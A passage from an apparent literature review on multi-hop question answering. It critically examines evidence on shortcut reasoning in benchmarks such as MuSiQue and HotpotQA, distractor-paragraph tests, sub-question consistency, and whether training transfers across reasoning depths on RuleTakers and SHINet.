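| Question without the paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
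| Disconnected-reasoning probe | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| People | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

The best model scored 49.8 on MuSiQue, 28 points below people. Trivedi and colleagues describe this gap as three times the one on earlier datasets. It shows that MuSiQue was hard for models of the time, but the scores of restricted models are better evidence about shortcuts.

Those rows show a large absolute improvement, but a less impressive one relative to the models' total scores. The model on which Trivedi and colleagues based the probe scored 47.3 on MuSiQue with the full input and 37.8 on the probe, or 80% of its full score. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the corresponding scores were 79.5 and 63.4, which is also 80%. MuSiQue therefore seems to be harder than 2WikiMultihopQA by about the same proportion for both disconnected and ordinary reading.

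The filter was also imperfect. When Trivedi and colleagues trained new models on the finished dataset and applied the filter again, 79.0% of the second questions passed. That is three times the original rate, but models could still answer about a fifth of the questions without the bridge entity. *ConRAG* (2026), which uses MuSiQue, overstates what the filter achieved when it says the dataset keeps only compositions in which no sub-question can be answered without its predecessor's answer.

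Trivedi and colleagues tested the main steps by leaving them out. Without the filter, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 instead of 32.0. Splitting the training and test questions at random raised its score even more, to 85.1, and a model that saw the paragraphs but no question scored 69.5. A model can apparently learn which answers to expect when the same single-hop questions and answers appear in both training and testing.

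The choice of distractors had a more surprising effect. On HotpotQA, a model without the question could identify the supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 67.6, so they must differ from the distractors somehow. On MuSiQue, its F1 was 0. When Trivedi and colleagues took MuSiQue's distractors from the whole of Wikipedia instead, the F1 rose to 66.4. Paragraphs that people have written questions about seem to be recognisably different from other Wikipedia paragraphs, even those a search has selected for their similarity to the question.

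Two results fit the argument about $p^k$ well. A model that divided the question into steps and answered them in order scored 57.9 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop and 28.1 on four-hop. A model that read everything at once scored about 42 regardless of the number of hops. We would expect a constant score from a model that often skips to the last step, although the longer questions may also differ in other ways.

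A stricter version of the dataset pairs each question with a copy that lacks the information for one of its hops. A model gets credit only if it correctly judges whether each question in the pair is answerable. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this version, compared with 34.8 for the best ordinary model. This is the most successful of the repairs, though partly because it requires a judgement that the one-paragraph model is poorly equipped to make.

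MuSiQue is still in use. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) tests models on all 2,417 answerable questions in MuSiQue's development set. Large language models have made it easier to compose new questions, but *BRIEF* (2024) warns that such questions can look complex without needing several sources, so it checks them before using them.

### False chains for prompted models

In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested whether prompted language models, which may never have trained on HotpotQA's examples, also take shortcuts.

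Bhuiya and colleagues first tried Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs, which had almost no effect. On 2,000 examples, the F1 of Llama 2 13B went from 50.3 to 51.7, and that of Mixtral 8x7B stayed at 58.0. They conclude that any shortcuts these models use must be subtler than matching words. The result could also mean that the models were connecting the paragraphs properly, and it isn't enough on its own to tell which explanation is right.

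Llama 2 13B also scored 44.2 on the probe for disconnected reasoning, compared with 68.7 on a set of complete examples. Bhuiya and colleagues take this as evidence that the model uses shortcuts. But the probe is less suitable for a large language model, which is more likely to have already learned the missing fact.

They then built a harder test, in which the false paragraphs form a complete chain of their own. One question is who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes made the remake. The first false paragraph describes *Road Blaster*, a vehicular combat game that Atari developed in 1983. In the second, Jonathan Fields made the 2003 remake of *Road Blaster*. GPT-4 answered correctly with the original paragraphs but chose Fields when the false ones were present.

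To make these chains, Bhuiya and colleagues took human-checked sub-questions from Tang and colleagues and changed a detail in them, such as a name or an adjective. GPT-4 then wrote a pair of paragraphs that answered the changed sub-questions with invented facts. Two or four of these false paragraphs replaced ordinary distractors, so each question still came with ten paragraphs. In some examples the false paragraphs came from the same chain, and in others they came from different chains and so didn't connect. For comparison, Bhuiya and colleagues fine-tuned Longformer, a relative of BERT designed for long texts, on HotpotQA.

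| Model | F1, original | F1, false paragraphs | Points lost, connected | Points lost, unconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 45.8 | 33.8 | 15 | 7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.7 | 53.2 | 16 | 13 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 | 52.7 | 24 | 25 |
| Longformer (fine-tuned) | 82.1 | 62.2 | 18 | 23 |

All five models did much worse with the false paragraphs. The fine-tuned Longformer lost more when the paragraphs didn't connect. It also lost the most, 24 points, when all the false paragraphs answered versions of the second sub-question, as one would expect from a model that looks for text resembling the last hop. Three of the four prompted models lost more when the paragraphs did connect, so they seem to have been misled more by false paragraphs that fit together. However, the test has fewer than 700 examples, and the connected and unconnected groups contain different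 questions, so gaps of a few points are weak evidence.

GPT-4 did better, though Bhuiya and colleagues tested it on only 250 examples. Its score fell by 7 points with two false paragraphs and by 14, to 77.0, with four. It was the strongest model they could test at the time, and later models may have less trouble.

Bhuiya and colleagues also claim that the false paragraphs don't affect people. Five participants answered 49 questions, each with four or five options, using only the relevant sentences. Their average accuracy was 70.6%, and combining their votes gave 84.6%. These results don't support the claim very well, because nobody answered the same questions without the false sentences. Some participants also described the questions as "a bit tricky".

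Some of the false chains are nearly correct. One question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The program changed "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 invented a second arena for the team's playoff games. A playoff game can also be a home game, so a model that picks the invented arena makes a smaller mistake than one that ignores the team.

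Choosing Jonathan Fields is a clearer error, but not necessarily a one-hop shortcut. A model would normally reach Fields by identifying *Road Blaster* in one paragraph and finding its remake in another, connecting two facts but overlooking the requirement that Bally Midway developed the game. A model could also reach Fields by matching only the words "2003 remake", and you can't tell from the final answer alone which happened.

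## Do models that answer a multi-hop question know its parts?

As the first section described, Tang and colleagues tested three systems on 1,000 HotpotQA questions and on the two parts of each. Their paper circulated in 2020 and appeared at a conference in 2021. One question asks in what year Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film in which Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a former New York police detective. The film is *End of Days*, and the band's song "Oh My God" came out on its soundtrack in 1999. Tang and colleagues report these answers from a system:

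| Question | Correct answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole question | 1999 | 1999 |
| Which film stars Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective? | *End of Days* | *True Lies* |
| In what year did Guns N' Roses perform a promo for *End of Days*? | 1999 | 1999 |

One of the distractors describes *True Lies*, another Schwarzenegger film. The system gave the right year but named the wrong film. Tang and colleagues suggest that it found "1999" by matching the band's name, a shortcut of the kind described in the previous section. This is plausible, but *End of Days* is a 1999 film, so the system could have taken the date from either supporting paragraph.

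### Splitting and checking the questions

Tang and colleagues split questions with a program from DecompRC, one of the three systems they tested. The program cut the Schwarzenegger question before and after "a movie". The first sub-question was "Which movie starring Arnold Schwarzenegger...", and an annotator corrected "starring" to "stars".

For each question, the annotators saw both sub-questions, their proposed answers and the two supporting paragraphs. They discarded questions that didn't need two steps or had a wrong reference answer. This should have removed many of the HotpotQA questions that one paragraph answers completely, but not those that a model can answer in one hop because the distractors are weak.

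The annotators apparently didn't see the distractors, so they couldn't check that each sub-question had only one answer among all ten paragraphs. Min, Zhong and colleagues (2019), who developed DecompRC, had already met this problem in *Multi-hop Reading Comprehension through Question Decomposition and Rescoring*. They had people answer the sub-questions of 50 bridge questions without seeing the originals. In three cases, the first sub-question had several possible answers. One of the originals asks which animal races every year at a certain college football game. Several games in the paragraphs fit the first sub-question, and only the animal race, mentioned in the second, shows which game is meant. Ambiguity like this can make a system fail a sub-question, but three in 50 is too few to explain a failure rate of about half.

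### Three systems designed to work in steps

All three systems use BERT, and their developers designed them to connect facts rather than jump to an answer.

*Dynamically Fused Graph Network for Multi-hop Reasoning* (Xiao, Qu and colleagues, 2019) presents DFGN, a model that selects the relevant paragraphs and builds a graph of the names in them. It links two names if, for example, they appear in the same sentence or match across paragraphs. It then picks out the names most relevant to the question and passes information from them to the names linked to them. A second round starts from the names just reached. For the Schwarzenegger question, this could lead from the actor to the film and then to the song.

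DecompRC splits a question into sub-questions in several ways. For each split, a reading model that can't combine information from different paragraphs answers the sub-questions in order, with the first answer inserted into the second sub-question. A separate network then chooses among the final answers.

*Cognitive Graph for Multi-Hop Reading Comprehension at Scale* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) describes CogQA, a system that starts with the entities in the question and reads the opening paragraph of each one's Wikipedia article. In each paragraph it marks possible answers and further entities to look up, along with the sentences that led to them. When no entities are left to look up, a second network chooses among the possible answers.

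A system designed this way doesn't necessarily reach its answers in steps. When Xiao and colleagues removed both rounds of message passing from DFGN, the part meant to connect facts, its F1 on HotpotQA fell only from 69.2 to 67.1.

### Calculating the failure rate

The table shows the percentage of the 1,000 examples on which each system got each combination of the three questions right, scored by exact match.

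| Whole question | First sub-question | Second sub-question | DFGN | DecompRC | CogQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 23.0 | 31.3 | 26.7 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 9.7 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 17.9 | 19.1 | 17.8 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4.9 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 17.0 | 18.6 | 22.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3.5 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
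| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16.5 | 11.9 | 14.8 |

DFGN answered 58.1% of the whole questions correctly, the sum of the first four rows. The second, third and fourth rows are the failures, so its sub-question failure rate is

$$\frac{9.7 + 17.9 + 7.5}{58.1} = \frac{35.1}{58.1} \approx 60.4\%$$

The same calculation gives 50.4% for DecompRC and 49.8% for CogQA.

Under the looser partial-match rule from the first section, the rates fall to about 49%, 38% and 39%, so strict scoring accounts for 11 or 12 points of each rate. But the number of failures hardly changes. DFGN has 351 under exact match and 348 under partial match. Its rate falls because the looser rule marks all three answers right in many more examples (363 instead of 230).

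Even partial match may be too strict. Tang and colleagues list "Mondelez International, Inc." and "the company Mondelez International" as a pair that should match, but the pair fails their rule as written, because neither string contains the other and their F1 is only about 0.67.

The overall scores also show that the systems don't depend on answering both parts. DFGN answered both sub-questions correctly for only 27.9% of the whole questions (23.0 + 4.9), but it got 58.1% of the whole questions right. With partial match, the figures are 40.5% and 71.1%.

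### The first fact makes little difference

DFGN answered both parts correctly for 39.6% of the multi-hop questions it got right (23.0 out of 58.1 percentage points), but for only 11.7% of those it got wrong (4.9 out of 41.9). This suggests that being able to answer the parts may help a system but isn't necessary.

Nearly all of this difference comes from the second sub-question, which has the same answer as the whole question. DFGN could answer the first sub-question for 56% of the whole questions it got right and 52% of those it got wrong. The figures are 61% and 59% for DecompRC, and 61% and 56% for CogQA. Under partial match, the gaps widen to between 7 and 11 points, so knowing the first fact has some connection to answering the whole question, but the link is surprisingly weak given that the model supposedly has to find that fact first.

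Stronger systems show the same pattern. In *Prompt-based Conservation Learning for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested HGN, which is also graph-based, and their own system, PCL, on the same 1,000 questions. The next table rearranges the published results to show how often each system got the whole question right, depending on which sub-questions it answered correctly.

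| System | Both right (%) | Only second right (%) | Only first right (%) | Neither right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 82 | 84 | 36 | 31 |
| DecompRC | 91 | 85 | 28 | 32 |
| CogQA | 88 | 75 | 20 | 16 |
| HGN | 93 | 88 | 23 | 28 |
| PCL | 96 | 95 | 29 | 23 |

When PCL or DFGN could answer the second sub-question, being able to name the bridge entity as well made almost no difference. That ability mattered most for CogQA, which has to look up entities one after another to reach an answer.

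The first column also shows that a system can answer both parts correctly and still get the whole question wrong. *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), a survey, reports that this happens in about 10% of the cases where both sub-questions were answered correctly. That is closer to the rates for DecompRC and CogQA than to DFGN's 18%. In an example from Deng and colleagues, HGN correctly named *Tuesdays with Morrie* as the film about Morrie Schwartz's living funeral and Mick Jackson as its director. But when asked who directed the film about the living funeral, it answered "Mick Albom", apparently a garbling of Mitch Albom, who wrote the book.

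The failures on the second sub-question are harder to explain by word matching. Among the whole questions that each system got right, DFGN missed the second sub-question 30% of the time, DecompRC 20% and CogQA 16%. A system that jumps to the last hop should find this sub-question easy, because it contains the same clues as the whole question and also names the bridge entity. The systems had found the same answer from a longer question and the same paragraphs, so the problem may have been the new wording.

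### Were the short questions unfamiliar?

One objection to the whole test is that a system fine-tuned on long, two-part questions may do badly on short ones simply because they look different from its training examples. Its failure to name *End of Days* would then be weak evidence of how it answered the original question. DFGN's exact-match scores are consistent with this objection, at 58.1% on the whole questions, 54.6% on the first sub-questions and 49.3% on the second.

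However, Yang and colleagues labelled about a fifth of HotpotQA's training questions as mostly single-hop. CogQA did slightly better on the sub-questions (58.6% and 54.0%) than on the whole questions (53.2%), so short questions can't have been much harder for it in general. Its failure rate was still 49.8% because the sub-questions it answered correctly often belonged to whole questions it got wrong.

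DecompRC is a better test of the objection. Min and colleagues trained its reader only on single-hop questions, from SQuAD and the easy part of HotpotQA, and included some ungrammatical ones so that it could handle the output of the splitting program. The sub-questions in the test came from the same splitting method, with corrections, so unfamiliar wording is an unlikely explanation for its failure rate of 50.4%. However, the system may sometimes have tried to split the short questions further, since it considers several ways of dividing each question.

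Deng and colleagues considered a related explanation, that a network forgets how to answer single-hop questions while learning to answer multi-hop ones. They first trained PCL on SQuAD, then froze the part of the network that had learned to represent the question and text, and added new parts for HotpotQA. PCL answered more questions of every kind correctly than HGN did, but among the multi-hop questions each model got right, PCL missed a part of about 41% and HGN about 42%. PCL's rate should be much lower than HGN's if forgetting were the main problem. (HGN's rate is approximate because the paper gives two different scores for its whole-question accuracy, 68.0% and 71.0%.)

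### Models trained on both kinds of question

A more direct way to address the objection is to train a model on whole questions and their parts together. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2022) did this in *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* with UnifiedQA and RAG, which write their answers instead of selecting a span. UnifiedQA answers from what it learned in training, without any passages. RAG normally searches for passages first, but Jiang and colleagues supplied them so that a failed search couldn't cause the errors. For each sub-question, they chose one passage that contained the answer and one that didn't. For the whole question, they combined the passages for both parts.

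Their main dataset was ComplexWebQuestions, which has about 27,600 training questions. One question asks on which continent people speak Limonese Creole. Its parts are the country where people speak it (Costa Rica) and the continent that country belongs to (North America). After fine-tuning on both kinds of question, the models had these exact-match scores:

| Model | First sub-question | Second sub-question | Whole question |
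|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 32.9 | 49.1 | 33.3 |
| RAG | 58.7 | 65.1 | 60.3 |

Both models did slightly better on the whole questions than on the first sub-questions. Jiang and colleagues had expected much lower scores on the whole questions, because a model that works in steps has two chances to make a mistake.

When the models answered both parts correctly, UnifiedQA got the whole question right 85% of the time and RAG 88%. When they answered only the second part correctly, UnifiedQA got the whole question right 46% of the time and RAG 75%. In one example, a model wrongly named the Indianapolis Colts as the winner of the 2006 NFC championship, an American football title, but still gave the correct stadium for the actual winner, the Seattle Seahawks.

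In the remaining 12–15% of cases with both parts right, the models failed to combine the facts. One model correctly named Mexico as the country where a certain brewery makes Corona Light, and Felipe Calderón as Mexico's president in 2011. But when asked for the 2011 president of the country where the brewery makes the beer, it answered Juan Manuel Santos, who was president of Colombia.

These models had trained on short questions, so unfamiliarity with such questions is unlikely to explain the inconsistency. This is only indirect evidence about the HotpotQA systems, though. Jiang and colleagues also tested their models on the 1,000 questions from Tang and colleagues, but UnifiedQA got only 1.2% of the whole questions right and RAG 6.2%. That is too few correct answers to tell whether training on both kinds of question would have reduced the failure rate on HotpotQA.

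### The second part shares its answer with the whole

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the 46% and 75% that the models take shortcuts around the first hop. They may be right, but even without shortcuts, we should expect success on the second sub-question to be the better predictor of success on the whole question, because the two have the same answer. If a model has often seen that answer in training, or if the answer stands out in the passages, both questions become easier. The first sub-question usually has a different answer, so it doesn't become easier for these reasons.

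Jiang and colleagues chose RAG's passages to include the answers, so the model always had a passage containing the final answer when it read the whole question. It could sometimes recognise the right answer there without identifying the bridge entity. RAG's success rate fell from 88% to 75% when it got the first part wrong, while the rate for UnifiedQA, which had no passages, fell from 85% to 46%.

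The scoring also makes the first part look less necessary than it is, because some first parts in ComplexWebQuestions have several answers and a model must give all of them. One question asks for the leader of France from 1979 until 2012, and its first sub-question asks who led France in 2012. The reference answer lists Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. A model answered only "Nicolas Sarkozy" and was marked wrong, but Sarkozy was the answer it needed for the whole question, so this mistake isn't evidence of a shortcut.

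Cases like this could be common. RAG answered 76% of the first sub-questions correctly for simple chains, like the question about Limonese Creole, but only 13–25% for the three question types whose first part tends to have a list of answers. For those types, the second sub-question also repeats the list for the model to choose from, which makes that sub-question easier than the whole question.

### Comparing two routes to the same answer

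Jiang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on whether the answers are correct. It compares what a model answers when it takes the parts in order with what it answers when it gets the whole question at once:

1. Ask the first sub-question and record the model's answer.
2. Insert that answer, right or wrong, into the second sub-question and record the final answer.
3. Ask the whole question, with added prompts for the intermediate answer and the final answer.
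4. Check whether the two intermediate answers agree, and whether the two final answers agree.

A model that normally works through the parts should give the same answers either way, even when it is wrong. If it wrongly places Limonese Creole in Brazil, it should answer "South America" both times.

| Model | Correct final answers, in steps (%) | Correct final answers, directly (%) | Intermediate answers agree (%) | Final answers agree (%) |
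|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 32.2 | 31.4 | 50.8 | 36.1 |
| RAG | 62.7 | 58.1 | 79.6 | 65.5 |

UnifiedQA was about equally accurate by both routes, but the two routes gave the same final answer only 36% of the time. Agreement was low partly because UnifiedQA often didn't know the answer. It was wrong about two-thirds of the time, and a model that is guessing may change its answer whenever the wording changes.

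RAG's results are more informative because it answered more of the questions correctly. For simple chains, its intermediate answers agreed 86.5% of the time and its final answers 67.5%. The intermediate answers therefore differed for 13.5% of questions and the final answers for 32.5%, so for at least 19% the model named the same bridge entity by both routes but gave different final answers. It evidently didn't always use the entity in the same way. Some of the differences may come from the passages, since RAG had more of them when it was given the whole question than when it was given the second part alone.

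The step-by-step results also show why a wrong first answer is weak evidence of a shortcut. When RAG answered step by step, 62.7% of its final answers were correct, although only 56.5% of its first answers were. For at least 6% of the questions, it therefore reached the right final answer after a wrong first one, probably because an incomplete list was often good enough.

### Two ways to train without real multi-hop questions

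Models that know the parts don't automatically learn to combine them. When Jiang and colleagues trained models only on sub-questions, the models were about half as accurate on whole questions as those trained on both sub-questions and whole questions. This was an early sign that training at one reasoning depth may not carry over to another. Real multi-hop questions are expensive because people have to write them, so Jiang and colleagues tried two substitutes.

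One approach was to join the two sub-questions end to end, with a placeholder in the second for the answer to the first. For example, a model might train on a question asking which artist recorded "Party Ain't Over", followed by one asking where in Georgia that artist lives. The correct response is the answer to the second question.

The other substitute was SPARQL, a formal language for searching databases. A SPARQL query for the same example lists the conditions that a place must meet: an artist recorded the song, that artist has lived in the place, and the place is in Georgia. The query makes each step explicit, and a program can generate many such queries from templates. The models learned to answer the queries without running them on a database.

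| Training material | UnifiedQA, whole questions | RAG, whole questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions only | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Sub-questions and joined pairs | 25.7 | 53.9 |
| SPARQL queries only | 24.8 | 51.6 |
| Sub-questions, joined pairs and SPARQL | 27.1 | 53.1 |
| Sub-questions and real multi-hop questions | 33.3 | 60.3 |

Joining the questions closed about half the gap for UnifiedQA and three-quarters for RAG. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to recognise paraphrases in pre-training, so they could treat two short questions and one long question as equivalent. The SPARQL result is more surprising because those models saw no English questions in this round of training. Using everything together helped UnifiedQA a little more but slightly reduced RAG's score.

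Jiang and colleagues measured these gains only by exact match. They didn't compare the two routes again after this training, so their results don't show whether the models had become more consistent. Higher scores also don't show that the models had started to use the first fact, because a model can still guess some final answers to joined pairs from the second question alone.

### Giving a model the parts

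A developer can supply the parts along with the question instead of training a model to find them. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) used one model to generate sub-questions for HotpotQA questions and another to answer them. A third model, based on RoBERTa, then answered the original question using the paragraphs, the sub-questions and the sentences containing their answers. Its F1 was 80.1, compared with 77.0 without the sub-questions and answer sentences.

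Most of the benefit came from the sentences. The model scored 80.2 with the sentences but not the sub-questions, 77.8 with the sub-questions and only the short answers, and 76.9 with the sub-questions alone. The answers came from a model and were sometimes wrong, which may have made the short ones less useful. But the results suggest that the parts helped mainly by directing the model to the relevant text.

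Supplying the parts helped much more on Jiang and Bansal's version of HotpotQA, where fake paragraphs make word matching unreliable. F1 rose from 65.2 to 76.2 there. On the original questions, supplying the parts added little because the model could often answer without them.

DecompRC, which has to answer the parts itself, also did better than an ordinary BERT model when Min and colleagues reversed comparison questions. For example, they changed "earlier" to "later" in a question about which of two writers was born earlier, which reverses the correct answer. They scored each pair of original and reversed questions by the lower of its two F1 scores. DecompRC averaged 55.8 and BERT 19.3. DecompRC finds both birth dates and then applies a fixed rule to compare them, so reversing the question changes only the rule. Bridge questions have no such rule to enforce the connection between steps, and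 the network that chooses DecompRC's final answer can select a correct one even if the first step went wrong.

The answers to sub-questions can also help people decide when to trust a system. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) reports that people who saw these answers were better at predicting how the system would behave on a particular question, provided the sub-questions were reasonably good. In Tang and colleagues' data, a wrong answer to the second sub-question would be a much stronger sign that the final answer is wrong than a wrong answer to the first. CogQA got the whole question right 75% of the time when it missed only the first part, but 20% when it missed only the second.

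## Does training on more steps carry over to fewer steps?

A model that solves two-step problems by taking one step and then the other should also be able to solve one-step problems. If a model trained on two-step problems can't, it has probably learned to answer them some other way. Testing a model on one-step problems is a broader test than asking it for the parts of a particular question, which it might fail only because it missed one fact.

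Systems fine-tuned on HotpotQA can't show whether training on more steps carries over to fewer, because many of the dataset's training questions need only one hop. Researchers can control the number of steps much better with artificial problems.

### Problems with a known number of steps

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced a collection of such problems, which later work calls RuleTakers. A program generates a short list of facts and rules in simple English, and a model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. Any fact that doesn't follow from the list counts as false. One list includes the fact that Bob is big and the rules that big people are rough and that all rough people are green. Proving "Bob is green" takes two steps, one for each rule. "Bob is big" takes no steps because it is already in the list, so it resembles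 a single-hop question.

Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on a mix of problems that took different numbers of steps. After training on problems of zero to three steps, the model scored at least 97.6% at every length from zero to five steps. After training on zero to two steps, it did just as well on those lengths, but scored only 71.1% on three steps and 37.2% on five. Mixed training can therefore produce a model that handles both short and long problems. But these models were trained on short problems too, so their scores don't show whether training on long ones alone would have been enough.

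### Training on one depth at a time

In *Can We Guide a Multi-Hop Reasoning Language Model to Incrementally Learn*, Lovón-Melgarejo, Moreno and colleagues (2022) sorted the RuleTakers problems by number of steps, fine-tuned a separate RoBERTa model on each group, and tested every model on every group. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Trained on | Tested on 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps |
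|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 99.99 | 43.51 | 26.52 | 22.94 | 12.78 |
| 1 step | 90.11 | 98.16 | 50.64 | 37.30 | 23.07 |
| 2 steps | 66.92 | 64.62 | 88.54 | 91.65 | 96.16 |
| 3 steps | 68.36 | 64.44 | 88.47 | 91.35 | 96.11 |
| 5 steps | 63.32 | 63.11 | 87.09 | 89.92 | 95.06 |

The two-step model scored 88.54% on two-step problems, but only 64.62% on one-step problems and 66.92% on problems that only required looking up a fact. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues conclude that models trained on problems with more steps struggle even with slightly easier ones, and that they don't build skills one step at a time as people do.

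The table supports a narrower conclusion, that transfer to fewer steps failed only when a model trained on two or more steps was tested on problems with one or none. The five-step model scored 87.09% on two-step problems, almost as high as the model trained on them, and the one-step model scored 90.11% on lookup. The last three rows are nearly identical, so the choice among those training depths made little difference.

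Two other results are odd. The two-step model did better on five steps (96.16%) than on two, although a longer proof offers more chances to go wrong. The zero-step model scored 12.78% on five steps, when random guessing would get about 50%.

### A cue that varies with depth

Clark and colleagues had seen the same below-chance scores in their own zero-step model and explain them in a footnote. Most of the deeper problems are about facts that follow from the rules. A model trained only on lookup learns to treat every fact that isn't in the list as false, so it gets these problems wrong.

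A simple preference for the answer "false" wouldn't produce this result, because many of the statements contain "not". If Bob is green, then "Bob is green" is true and "Bob is not green" is false. The zero-step model answers as if Bob weren't green, so it gets both wrong. The useful cue is therefore whether the underlying fact follows from the list, not whether the statement is true.

About half of the statements in the whole collection are about facts that follow, but sorting the problems by depth upsets this balance. The depth of a fact that doesn't follow depends on how soon the attempt to prove it fails. Most of these attempts presumably fail early, so few such facts end up among the deep problems.

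The same imbalance could explain the two-step model's high score on five steps. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues don't explain that score, so this is an inference from their table. Suppose that at depths of one or more, the zero-step model gets every problem wrong if the fact follows and right if it doesn't. If $p$ is the share of problems whose fact follows, the model's accuracy is $1 - p$. A model that instead assumes every fact follows would have an accuracy of $p$.

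| Steps in the test | Zero-step model | Assuming every fact follows | Two-step model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.51 | 56.49 | 64.62 |
| 2 | 26.52 | 73.48 | 88.54 |
| 3 | 22.94 | 77.06 | 91.65 |
| 5 | 12.78 | 87.22 | 96.16 |

The two-step model's scores rise with depth in the same order as $p$. It beat the crude assumption by 8 to 15 points at each depth, so it had learned more than that. Even if it got every problem right when the fact followed, it must have got most of the others wrong at one step:

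$$\frac{64.62 - 56.49}{43.51} \approx 19\%$$

The same calculation gives 57% for two steps, 64% for three and 70% for five. On this reading, the two-step model does badly on one-step problems mainly because it accepts facts that don't follow. It could have learned to do this from its training problems, where roughly three-quarters of the facts did follow. The one-step training problems were closer to balanced, which may be why the model trained on them did so much better on lookup.

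This would still be a shortcut, but accepting conclusions too readily is different from being able to take two steps but not one. Separate scores for facts that follow and facts that don't would show which description fits the model better.

### Smaller drops on chains of facts

Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues repeated the experiment on SHINet, a dataset they built from two databases of general knowledge. As an invented example, a sparrow is a songbird, a songbird is a bird, and a bird can fly, so a sparrow can fly. They would count this as two hops, although it uses three facts. A one-hop problem uses two facts, so both kinds require combining facts.

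The models read the relevant facts mixed with distractors and judged whether the conclusion was true. The chain's first fact was missing from 40% of the training problems, which encouraged the models to use knowledge from pre-training. The models in the last two rows of the table were trained with different distractors, as described below.

| Training | XLNet, 1 hop | XLNet, 2 hops | BERT, 1 hop | BERT, 2 hops | RoBERTa, 1 hop | RoBERTa, 2 hops |
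|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hop | 99.71 | 86.00 | 98.96 | 89.75 | 99.80 | 96.23 |
| Two hops | 96.31 | 99.82 | 77.75 | 87.25 | 98.77 | 99.99 |
| Both, mixed | 98.89 | 89.06 | 99.23 | 94.63 | 99.71 | 93.44 |
| Two hops, guided distractors | 99.84 | 99.99 | 84.16 | 95.23 | 99.94 | 100 |
| Two hops, individual distractors | 60.81 | 56.77 | 62.37 | 57.16 | 60.48 | 56.23 |

All three models trained on two hops did worse on one hop than on two, but RoBERTa lost only 1.2 points and XLNet 3.5. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues conclude that one-hop models can extend their reasoning to two hops while two-hop models struggle with one, but their figures for XLNet and RoBERTa suggest the reverse. XLNet scored 96.31% when trained on two hops and tested on one, and 86.00% when trained on one and tested on two. Jiang and colleagues also found poor transfer from single-hop to multi-hop questions.

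BERT lost 9.5 points, but it scored only 87.25% on the two-hop problems it had trained on, and the one-hop BERT did better on both tests. The two-hop BERT seems not to have learned the two-hop task well, so its low one-hop score is weak evidence about transfer.

Training on mixed depths worked less well here than on RuleTakers. Compared with two-hop training, it raised every model's one-hop score, but it lowered XLNet's two-hop score by almost 11 points and RoBERTa's by 6.5.

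### Distractors that give away a step

Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues also tried to improve two-hop training by changing the distractors. Their standard "shared" distractors are two false facts that connect two things on the chain through the same wrong intermediate, such as "a sparrow is a reptile" and "a reptile is a bird". The "individual" distractors use different intermediates, so the false facts don't connect. The "guided" version keeps the shared pair and adds a direct link between the two things, such as "a sparrow is a bird".

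This link follows correctly from the chain's first two facts, so calling it a distractor is misleading. A model that uses it has only one hop left. Guided training therefore partly turns two-hop problems into one-hop problems, which may be why it helps on the one-hop test.

The test problems had shared distractors and lacked the added link, so the models couldn't use that link. XLNet and RoBERTa still scored above 99.8% on both tests after guided training. BERT scored 84.16% on one hop, well below its 99.23% after mixed training.

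The models trained with individual distractors scored only 56% to 62%, even on problems with the same number of hops as in training. Whether the false facts connect to each other shouldn't affect a model that follows the true ones. These models had probably learned to rely on some pattern in the distractors that was absent from the test. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues treat the result as evidence that shared distractors help a model reason. It could equally mean that the other models scored high partly because they saw the same kind of distractor in training and testing.

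Guided training also did little for RuleTakers. Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues trained a model on guided SHINet problems, then on a small amount of two-step RuleTakers data. It scored 65.18% on one-step problems, compared with 64.62% for the ordinary two-step model. Guided training helped more on a multiple-choice test about word meanings, where the scores were 54.74% with guided training and 49.04% with shared distractors.

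Another way to teach a model the steps is to supply them during training. *PRover* (2020) presents a model that produces a proof along with each answer to a RuleTakers problem. After training only on zero-step problems, it did 15% better than the model from Clark and colleagues on a test with up to five steps. This is transfer from short problems to long ones. The reverse would be worth testing, since a model that has to produce a proof may be less likely to accept a fact that doesn't follow.

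### Repeated and reordered premises

Balanced training problems don't necessarily produce reliable reasoning either. In *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight language models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 100,000 logic problems that each required at most three steps. Each depth had the same number of problems, and the conclusion followed in exactly half of the problems at each depth, so the training set didn't have the imbalance found in the sorted RuleTakers problems.

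In one example, the premises are that Alice is not judgmental or she is sincere, that she is judgmental or she is timid, and that she is not timid. It follows that she is sincere. Every training premise was either a simple statement, such as "Alice is not timid", or two simple statements joined by "or".

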